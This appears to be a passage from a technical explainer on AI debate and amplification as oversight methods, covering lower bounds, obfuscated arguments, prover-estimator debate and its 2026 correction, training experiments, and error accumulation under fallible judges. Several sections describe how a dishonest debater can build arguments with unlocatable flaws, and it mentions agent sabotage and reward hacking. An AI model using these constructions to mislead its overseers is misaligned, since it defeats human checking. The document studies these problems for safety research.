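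### Why other protocols cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of leaves that must be judged. It holds even when the judge and an honest challenger act as one checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to the defender without limit, and can choose each leaf based on earlier judgments. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers, a checker that errs with probability at most ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs judgments on at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* leaves. For the tree with 66 true pieces out of 99 and a depth of five, an error rate of 5% requires about 790 judgments. The debate needs about 2,600, so no protocol of this kind can improve on it by more than a factor of about three.

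The proof uses the liar's side of the linear program. If a liar draws a sensitive block at random in proportion to the weights *w*(*B*), each piece is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ. The random block therefore gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's looks on average, no matter how the checker divides them among the pieces, so some block gets no more than that share. The liar can pick that block, then pick a block in the same way inside each of its pieces, and continue down to the leaves. Changing the leaves chosen this way would reverse the main answer, but together they get at most 1/ρ^*d* of the checker's looks. A checker that makes *m* looks will touch any of these leaves with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*, and if it touches none of them, it can't tell the true case from the false one.

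The power of *d* appears because each level of splitting multiplies the difficulty. Gilmer and colleagues studied rules nested inside copies of themselves. Under such nesting, ordinary block sensitivity can grow faster than its value for a single copy suggests. One rule with six inputs has a block sensitivity of 4, but over many levels of nesting, this grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level. They prove that in the long run, block sensitivity and its fractional version always grow at the same rate.

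The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that each leaf is a different question. If all the leaves under an "all must be true" split are the same question, one judgment settles them all, however wide the split is. Real arguments often reuse evidence, so they may take less work to check than the bound suggests.

The second assumption is that human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask them. The bound therefore also counts questions the challenger asks in private. The theorem does not cover an AI challenger that has learned to predict human answers well enough to recognise a false one. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment as some classical proof systems require, but leave open whether a weaker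 relaxation would help.

### The calculation with one bad step

This protocol doesn't help with the calculation of 1,024 steps. Repeatedly halving it under the rule "all must be true" gives a ρ of 2 at each of ten levels, so ρ^*d* is 1,024, the number of steps. If one step is wrong, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. After 1,024 debates, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has found the error, whereas a judge who spent the same effort reading the steps in order would certainly find it.

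Changing the tree's shape doesn't help. Splitting the calculation into 32 parts and each part into 32 steps gives 32^2, which is again 1,024. For this rule, ρ always equals the width, so ρ^*d* always equals the number of leaves.

Cross-examination can settle the same dispute with a single check, but only if the challenger can find the bad step. The challenger can then claim "one is false, and here it is", for which ρ is 1 at every level. Otherwise, the parties need about a thousand debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the judge would still need to read only a logarithmic amount when debaters have limited computing power.

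An AI challenger could easily redo 1,024 written steps, so cross-examination is the better method for this calculation. The random draw is more useful when the full argument is too long to write out and its conclusion has a wide margin, as in the tree with 9.5 billion leaves. Neither method helps much when an argument is long, fragile and hard to search.

### When a fragile argument is correct

If the limit on ρ is 4 and exactly 50 of 99 papers support the finding, an honest defender cannot win the debate. It has to list those 50 papers, and the challenger objects that ρ is 50. A defender who falsely answers "no" can stay within the limit by naming 66 papers that supposedly do not support the finding, but the challenger will expose the false claim after enough debates. Neither answer can be defended successfully, so the debate leaves the question undecided.

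Li and colleagues defend this as a natural restriction, arguing that we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would collapse if a single one changed. The stability bound supports their view, since with a 1% chance of error per paper, a bare majority of 50 could be wrong half the time even if nobody lies.

This reasoning is weaker when the pieces are precise. Every step in a mathematical proof may be essential, but that is no reason to distrust the proof if a computer can check each one. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, which has the same restriction, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues acknowledge that some correct arguments will fail. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for fuzzier ones. They describe it as an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one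 of these two classes.

A single exception can falsify some important safety claims, such as the claim that none of the 1,024 actions an AI agent took last month was sabotage. Deciding whether an action was sabotage can also take difficult judgment. So even if the agent behaved well, the correct argument in its defense is both fragile and fuzzy. Suspicion of that argument is reasonable, because a reviewer who samples a few actions could miss a bad one. But the developer still has to decide whether to keep using the agent, and a protocol that rejects the argument doesn't help with that decision.

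Asking three reviewers about each action and taking the majority answer makes each verdict more reliable, but it does not make a bad action easier to find. If the defender says all three would find every action harmless, the extra level has a ρ of 3/2, which raises the total from 1,024 to 1,536.

A defender can instead look for a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and needs to find only one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies so many tests that the case for a program does not depend on any single one. This works for claims about how the program usually behaves, but less well for the claim that it has no hidden flaw, because every test may miss the same rare trigger.

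The parties can also raise the limit. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because more sensitive arguments take more computation to verify. With a limit of 1,024 and a depth of one, an honest defender can win the debate about the agent's actions, but the judge would do about as much work as reviewing every action.

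## Flaws that neither side can locate

Cross-examination works only if the challenger can find the false piece, and random draws work only if a false conclusion requires many false pieces. Neither method works against an **obfuscated argument**, which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, even though both may be sure it exists. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could build such arguments by hand, and said they knew of no remedy.

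### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers. Many of the first judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano began accepting only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Someone who missed an easy problem would probably find the debated ones too hard. Another person, who didn't see the debate, decided what the wording of a problem meant.

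Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to counter each one.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|
| Give vague answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and each round continues with one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that are misleading when taken together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
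| Change the meaning of an ambiguous statement later on | A teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers questions about it |
| Return to the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next question |

After all these changes, a dishonest debater could still present a large tree of plausible statements with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but seemed to have no way to find the mistake except by checking every statement, because the early splits didn't show which half contained it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such a tree for every physics question they were studying.

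Honest arguments looked much the same. In one example, less than half of the honest tree was written out, and that part had about 30 statements, many of which could each have undermined the conclusion if wrong. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other says is flawed somewhere, whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Accepting both kinds of argument lets false claims through (a loss of soundness), and rejecting both blocks true claims that have honest arguments (a loss of completeness).

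An expert may know the right answer and still be unable to find the flaw in an argument, because experts often rely on concepts and intuitions built up over many examples. An argument for a layperson can't use these, so its structure can be very different from the expert's own reasoning. The expert can then tell by intuition that the conclusion is wrong, but not which of the 30 statements to challenge.

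These findings come from the debaters' own attempts to find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks a related statement, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and offers two pieces:

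- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two pieces is false. If A is false, the first piece is false, and the second is true because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, the second piece is false because F is false. Someone who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which piece to attack.

The debater can defend each piece in the same way, using a new statement that seems 50% likely. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which is false, and as far as anyone can tell it could be any of them.

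In a debate held in ordinary language, the chosen statements must also sound like ones an honest debater would use, and each must be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano give the clearest example, which uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that this number is prime.

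A computer can quickly show that this is false. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, builds on the fact that if *N* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*N* − 1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. Such tests are fast even for a 617-digit number. Finding the factors is much harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

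The dishonest debater argues that if *N* were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, then divides this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows from the test that one of these claims is false. But reliably choosing the right half each round would amount to factoring *N*, so the honest debater has to guess. After about 1,000 halvings, the debate reaches a single number, and the chance that it is the factor is less than one in 10^300. The judge divides *N* by it, almost certainly finds a remainder, and rules for the dishonest debater.

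*N* is prime if and only if no part of the range contains a factor, so correct answers to the pieces would always give the correct conclusion. The judge makes no mistake either, since the last number isn't a factor. Oversight fails only because nobody can find the false piece. Two debaters with unlimited computing power could find it by factoring *N*, so this example doesn't contradict the theorem that debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE.

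The honest debater can also argue directly that *N* is not prime, using the result of the test and a proof that the test is reliable. Suppose the proof makes two claims, that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply, "I don't know which claim is wrong, but one of them must be, because my own argument is good." The honest debater said the same thing about the two halves of the range.

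Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If a capable opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, that is evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They believe practical cases, like their physics trees, may not offer such a clear contrast.

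### Why amplification has the same weakness

Iterated amplification has no dishonest opponent, but it can still go wrong in this way. Suppose the human expert asks whether *N* is prime and splits the possible factors into ranges. The AI model answers that each range contains no factor, which is wrong for only one range, and the expert wrongly concludes that *N* is prime. Training the model to answer individual questions more accurately would hardly help, because "no factor" is already the right answer nearly every time.

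The expert could split the problem better by asking for the result of a primality test, but would have to know that the split by range is bad. According to the reply on amplification in the comments below their post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split containing questions that the model can't answer. Without examining the whole tree, an overseer can't always distinguish such a split from a good one that gives the right answer.

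Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers may only be able to trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Asking questions with a planted answer

An honest debater might expose a bluff by testing whether the other side can answer such questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this could work for factoring. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes, gives the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that hasn't seen the debate, and asks whether a certain range contains a factor. If the copy wrongly says no, the honest debater reveals the factor and wins.

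The copy could avoid this by saying it doesn't know. That would suggest the original debater doesn't know the answers it gave about *N* either, but only if the planted question is about as hard as the real one. The reply to this objection in the comments on the post is that nobody involved knew how to state such a similarity condition in a useful form.

For some problems, it is also infeasible to create a question with a known answer. One example is a proof-of-work puzzle whose solution must make a cryptographic hash function produce a fixed output. With a good hash function, even finding one puzzle together with its solution is hard, so a debater would have no solved puzzle to plant.

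### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose **prover-estimator debate**, in which nobody has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. One AI system, the prover, answers the question, splits it into pieces and decides which piece to examine next. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the pieces. If the prover hides a false piece among many, the estimator can assign some doubt to each one, and the prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

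Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. For a tree of depth *d* whose splits have a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ, a debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the main question "yes" or "no". The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". The rules draw an answer at random with that probability, and the prover receives 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) if the draw matches its own answer.
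2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* pieces.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the pieces one after another, and each may depend on the answers drawn for earlier pieces. The combining rule turns the drawn answers into an answer to the current claim, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
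4. If the prover said "too low", its reward is this number minus the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. If it said "too high", the reward is the reverse. If it said "about right", it gets nothing.
5. The prover picks one piece, which becomes the claim for the next round. At a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the drawn one.

The rewards in step 4 are multiplied by 1/ρ^*d* in the first round, and this multiplier grows by a factor of ρ each round until it reaches 1 at the leaf. An estimator that lies early therefore faces a larger penalty later, when the prover exposes the lie.

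For example, suppose a true claim rests on three true pieces, the rule is "most must be true", and the judge can decide each piece directly. Any two pieces form a sensitive block, so ρ is 1.5. An honest estimator gives the claim a probability of 100%, and the prover then receives only 1/1.5², or about 0.44.

Now suppose the estimator falsely gives the claim a probability of 0%. The prover loses the initial 0.44, but it says "too low" and presents its three pieces. The estimator has two main options:

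- **It tells the truth about the pieces.** The combining rule returns "yes", which contradicts the estimator's earlier 0%. The prover receives 1/1.5, or about 0.67.
- **It keeps lying.** To make the combined answer "no" in every draw, it can let at most one piece be true each time. At least one piece then has an overall probability of 33% or less. The prover picks that piece and says "too low", the judge finds that it is true, and the prover receives at least 0.67.

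Either way, the lie costs the estimator more than it saved.

### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness requires that the prover can answer every piece in its tree correctly and that every split is ρ-stable at the correct answers. If each condition holds for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, an honest prover can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

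Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward below *P*/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η, where *P* is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that a larger estimator can make smaller. This bound doesn't require stable splits or pieces that anyone can answer, so it also covers obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety.

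Together, the two results show that the prover is rewarded for correct answers. Suppose each completeness condition fails for at most 1% of questions, η is 1% of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, and training brings both systems' rewards to within that amount of what their best strategies would earn. The prover then answers fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

But the honest prover's guaranteed reward is small. It is about 1/3,400 for a claim that 66 of 99 pieces are true at every level of a tree of depth five, although the prover can gain or lose up to 1 in the final round alone. For the calculation of 1,024 steps, split in half ten times, it is 1/2,048. As with Li and colleagues' protocol, a fragile tree gives very little advantage over random search.

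Another difficulty is the size of the estimator, which the theorem requires to be a circuit with on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η² gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits and each gate may consult the prover's strategy. The exponential term appears because the estimator must handle every possible combination of answers to the *q* pieces. For a split into 99 papers, 2^(3*q*) has 90 digits, so the number of pieces must stay small.

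Small trees also take a lot of computation. With three pieces per split, all true, the rule "most must be true" and a depth of five, the honest prover's reward is about 0.09. If η is 5% of that, the bound on the estimator's computation is about two billion, before multiplying by the length of the question and an unspecified constant. The tree has only 243 leaves. Each further level triples the number of leaves and multiplies the bound by about 3.2 at depth five, falling toward 2.25 as the tree gets deeper, so by this bound the protocol saves computation only in very deep trees. A good estimator may need much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

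Li and colleagues' later protocol avoids this problem because its challenger only has to solve a linear program. Its guarantee also holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

### Probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth

The soundness proof depends on the estimator's probabilities being **indistinguishable** from the truth. This means that no test the prover could carry out gives noticeably different average results, over many questions, for answers drawn from those probabilities and for the true answers. The probabilities can leave the true answers uncertain, as long as the prover can't exploit that uncertainty.

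Factoring shows why this is enough. Suppose the prover falsely claims that *N* is prime and divides the range into 1,024 parts, and neither side knows which part contains the factor. The estimator gives each part a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor, and every draw places the factor in exactly one part. The combining rule then always returns "not prime", which matches the estimator's initial answer, so the prover has no contradiction to exploit.

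The prover can still pick a part and claim that the estimator's probability of a factor there is too high. It will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024. Before the round's scaling, it gains 1/1,024 each time it is right and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is wrong, so on average it gains nothing.

If the prover had secret access to the factors of one particular number, it could beat the estimator on that number. The guarantee only rules out this happening often across the questions the systems are given.

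To prove that a suitable estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. They look for a test that separates these probabilities from the truth, adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference, and repeat. A standard result about online gradient descent, the method used for these adjustments, limits the number of steps and therefore the size of the final circuit.

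Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists but not that ordinary training will find it.

### The correction of July 2026

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper because its main theorem failed under the original definition of stability. That definition measured errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the estimator's probability for each piece given the answers drawn for earlier pieces. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which are the overall probabilities for each piece.

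The two definitions differ when errors occur together. Suppose all 99 papers support a finding, but the estimator has all of them supporting it in 99% of its draws and none of them supporting it in the other 1%. Each paper's marginal probability is off by one percentage point. But if a draw has the first paper not supporting the finding, the estimator gives the second a 0% probability of supporting it, so that conditional probability is off by 100 points.

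The original definition of stability covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth, which excluded this one. An argument could therefore count as so stable that errors shrank at every level, even though this estimator passes the whole 1% error on to the main claim. The prover can't easily punish the 100-point error either, because it appears only in the 1% of draws where the first paper comes out false.

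Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) illustrated the original idea in *Prover-Estimator Debate* with an argument in which 90% confidence in each piece would justify, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. But if the pieces all fail together, the main claim is only 90% likely. Under the corrected definition, errors are never guaranteed to shrink, because an estimator can always make the relevant pieces fail at the same time. Therefore ρ is at least 1, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls with every level unless ρ is exactly 1.

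The correction also weakens a proposed way to obtain stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving described a construction, based on work by von Neumann, that replaces each leaf with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Voting helps if errors rarely coincide. Under the corrected definition they may coincide, so even with a vote at each leaf, an "all must be true" split above the leaves still has a ρ equal to the split's width. Even before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving considered it an open question whether a judge could tell that pieces of evidence were independent.

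### Barnes's doubt

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in 2025, before the correction. She praised the formal work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that repeatedly split questions. The original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. A protocol can be sound by rejecting both, and prover-estimator debate doesn't give an honest prover a way to win with the arguments in the 2020 examples.

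She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One is that it may rarely arise in practice. Her method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and honest debaters might usually find a compact, stable argument if they looked for one. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in 2020 had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

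The other is a protocol that detects when the debaters could find a flaw if there was one. A judge could then trust the proof about the primality test, which mathematicians can check using familiar concepts, while rejecting the split into ranges. Neither prover-estimator debate nor Li and colleagues' protocol makes this distinction. Both assess how fragile the argument is, not how easily the debaters could search it for flaws.

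Irving agreed with Barnes and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments. He thought experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

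Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked Barnes to explain her doubt. He suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that these arguments need only threaten completeness, and that the theorem should change their views. He also asked whether she was concerned that the proof of a small estimator was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness.

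Pfau agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority, and proposed a test. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a particular other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different, equally correct proof, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what independent evidence that a proof is natural would look like.

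Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both sides have similar abilities, for example because they are copies of the same model. He added that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. A stronger or very different prover could steer an argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

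### Attempts to train debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a certain answer was correct. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, played the prover and the estimator, and larger models replaced the human judge at the leaves.

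Training ran for up to 100 rounds. After each round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning.

Neither model improved clearly. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, and the run with the larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

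A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's pieces had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every piece a probability near 50% even though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, not merely to small scale. Their experiment can't establish this because the models were too weak to split questions coherently, so the theorem's conditions for an honest prover were not met. The prover also barely changed, so the results give little information about what a well-trained one would do.

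The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, because the estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on individual pieces instead of playing a zero-sum game in which the prover profits from the estimator's contradictions. The results show that training can fail well before obfuscation becomes an issue. But Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow and included no test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the results don't establish whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

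Other forms of debate have given better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment on mathematics tasks with known answers, with a language model as the judge. When the researchers trained a single model to get high scores from this judge, the scores kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When they trained two models to argue against each other, accuracy rose along with the judge's scores. This is evidence that an opponent can make a judge harder to fool, but there may still be flaws that neither side can locate, even if the opponent exposes ordinary mistakes.

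## How errors build up when the judge is sometimes wrong

The theory of debate assumes that the judge is never wrong about a leaf. A real judge sometimes misreads a line or misses a flaw, and these mistakes can make the final verdict wrong even if every split is exact and somebody always finds the bad piece.

Suppose a judge checks all *N* steps of a calculation and errs on each one with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance of getting every step right is (1 − ε)^*N*. A judge who is right 99.9% of the time gets through 1,024 steps without a mistake 36% of the time. For a judge who is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 30,000.

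Under the rule "all must be true", most of the harm comes from false alarms. The judge who is right 99.9% of the time still rejects a correct calculation 64% of the time, so completeness is poor. Soundness hardly suffers, because if one step is wrong, that judge accepts the calculation only by missing the bad step and making no mistake on the other 1,023, which happens less than 0.04% of the time.

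Errors in different steps may also be correlated. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If each of *N* steps has an error rate of ε, the chance of getting every step right is at least 1 − *N*ε, when no two errors ever occur together, and at most 1 − ε, when all the errors always occur together. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance of getting 1,024 steps right is between 89.8% and 99.99%. Independent errors give 90.3%, close to the lower limit.

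### A bound for any tree

A similar bound covers other combining rules. It uses ρ, which measures how easily a few wrong pieces can flip the combined answer. In a ρ-stable split, if each piece is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, whether or not the errors are independent.

The bound for a whole tree follows by applying this one level at a time. If the judge errs on each leaf with probability at most ε, each answer one level up is wrong with probability at most ρε. Those answers are the pieces of the next split, so each answer above them is wrong with probability at most ρ²ε. After *d* levels, the answer to the main question is wrong with probability at most **ρ^*d* · ε**. This bound requires that every split is exact and ρ-stable, and that the combining rules are applied without error.

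For example, if the judge errs on 0.1% of leaves, ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels, the final answer is wrong at most 64 × 0.1%, or 6.4%, of the time. Under the "all must be true" rule, ρ^*d* is the number of leaves, so the bound is the number of leaves times ε, as in Aksu's lower limit. In the tree of depth five where 66 of 99 pieces are true at every level, ρ^*d* is about 880. For the bound to guarantee a final error below 5%, the judge can err on at most about one leaf in 17,600.

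No one can tighten this bound without knowing how the errors are related. When 66 of 99 papers support a finding and the judge errs on 1% of papers, the bound is 3.9%. The verdict is wrong that often if the judge misjudges a random group of 17 supporting papers together 3.9% of the time and makes no other mistakes. If errors are independent, the judge makes 17 or more mistakes among the 66 less than once in 10^18 cases. Independence therefore makes a huge difference to a claim with a wide margin, but very little to a claim that needs every piece to be true.

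### What a fallible judge does to a debate

The same number, ρ^*d*, determines how accurate the judge must be in a debate that picks pieces at random. In the tree of depth five, catching a lie with 95% probability takes about 2,600 debates, and a single loss rejects the defender's answer. But if the judge errs independently on 0.1% of leaves, an honest defender will lose at least one of those debates 93% of the time.

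Counting losses helps only a little in telling an honest defender from a liar. The honest defender loses 2.6 debates on average and a liar may lose only about 5.5, so an honest defender will often lose as many as a liar by chance.

A remedy that takes less work is to recheck only the leaves on which the defender lost a debate, and to count a loss only if three separate judgments all go against the defender. If the judgments' errors are independent, the chance that an honest defender loses any of the 2,600 debates falls below 3 in a million. A false leaf still fails all three judgments 99.7% of the time, and the judge does little extra work because losses are rare.

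### Voting until one answer is ahead

An efficient way to repeat a judgment is to collect votes until one answer leads by *k*. If there are two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability *p*, the correct answer wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

This is because flipping every vote in a sequence that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the flipped sequence. Every winning sequence pairs with a losing one, so the odds in favour of the correct answer are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1. With 99% accuracy and a lead of four, they are about 96 million to 1.

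*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how large a lead a long task needs. The next table applies it to a million steps that must all be right.

| Error rate of a single vote | Required lead *k* | Average votes per step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
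| 10% | 7 | 8.7 | 81% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 98% |

A lead of four votes is therefore enough for a 90% chance of overall success at a 1% error rate, and a lead of eight is enough at 10%. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct decision by 99 in the first case and by 9 in the second, so the required lead *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a 1% error rate, a lead of five is enough for a billion steps.

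Voting takes much less work when each vote covers a small piece. If one agent carries out 1,000 steps at a time with a 1% error rate per step, its whole answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts, and most of the work goes into attempts that match no other attempt. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, completing a million steps this way would take more than 10,000 times as much work as voting on each step separately.

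### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method in November 2025 by having a system called MAKER solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

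For each move, MAKER made separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each prompt gave the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The voting brought the run to more than three million calls, and MAKER made every move correctly.

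In trial runs on a sample of moves, more advanced reasoning models were not accurate enough to justify their higher price. Choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves needed more.

MAKER also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Removing them barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare. But confused answers tended to cluster on particular moves. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

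One move took 18 votes to decide. The wrong sample responses for it treated the wrong end of a written list as the top of a stack, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. They also wrote the resulting position in two ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers and made it easier for the correct one to get ahead.

This was an easy case for voting. The strategy fixed every step in advance, the steps were nearly identical, and each had one correct answer, so a program could check whether two answers matched exactly. Because the correct moves were known, the researchers could also measure the error rate before the full run. Voting is harder to apply to a review of 99 papers, because somebody has to decide what the pieces are, some papers are much harder to judge than others, and two sound assessments may use different words.

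In a smaller experiment, the agents had to find the splits themselves, breaking multiplication problems into simpler ones and voting on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication also has well-known splits and a single correct answer.

### More attempts and more checks

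A system can also retry each step until the result passes a check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that retrying does not make the accepted results more reliable. If 1% of the results that pass are wrong, that share stays at 1% however many attempts the system is allowed. Extra attempts only reduce the chance that it runs out before a result passes.

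Liu and colleagues also calculate how good the check must be. If no later step can repair an error, then for all *N* steps to be right with probability 1 − δ, the share of accepted results that are wrong must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*). For 1,024 steps and a 95% chance of success, the limit is about 1 in 20,000.

Adding different checks helps if their errors are independent. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the check's pass rate for right answers to its pass rate for wrong ones. Suppose a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the ratio is 4. An answer that starts with a 55% chance of being right has an 83% chance after passing one such check and 99.9% after five. A majority vote would need about 1,400 answers, each 55% likely to be right, to guarantee the same reliability.

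However, only a third of right answers pass all five checks. Liu and colleagues find that requiring every checker to approve can make acceptance very rare as tasks get longer. Under suitable conditions, accepting whatever a majority of checkers approve avoids this.

### When the combining step is unreliable

A program can count verdicts without error, but in iterated amplification a person or a model combines the answers to the subquestions into an answer to the question above them, and can make mistakes in doing so. A tree with three pieces per split and a depth of four has 81 leaves and 40 combining steps. If each leaf and combining step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and all 121 must be right, Aksu's formula gives the final answer a 30% chance of being correct.

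The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem for circuits in 1956. In his model, every gate combines a few bits and, with probability ε, outputs the opposite of what it should. His solution alternates computation with correction. Each correction stage feeds three separately computed copies of a bit into a gate that returns the majority.

Let *a* be the probability that each copy is wrong. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three copies are wrong with probability 3*a*² − 2*a*³. The majority gate can also fail, so its output is wrong with probability

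ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*a*² − 2*a*³).

If gates fail 1% of the time and the copies start with a 10% error rate, one layer of majority gates reduces it to 3.7%, a second to 1.4%, and further layers to just over 1%. It cannot fall below 1%, because the last gate may fail. If gates fail 20% of the time, the error rate of initially perfect copies rises to 20%, 26% and 30% after one, two and three layers. It eventually approaches 50%, where the output carries no information about the original bit.

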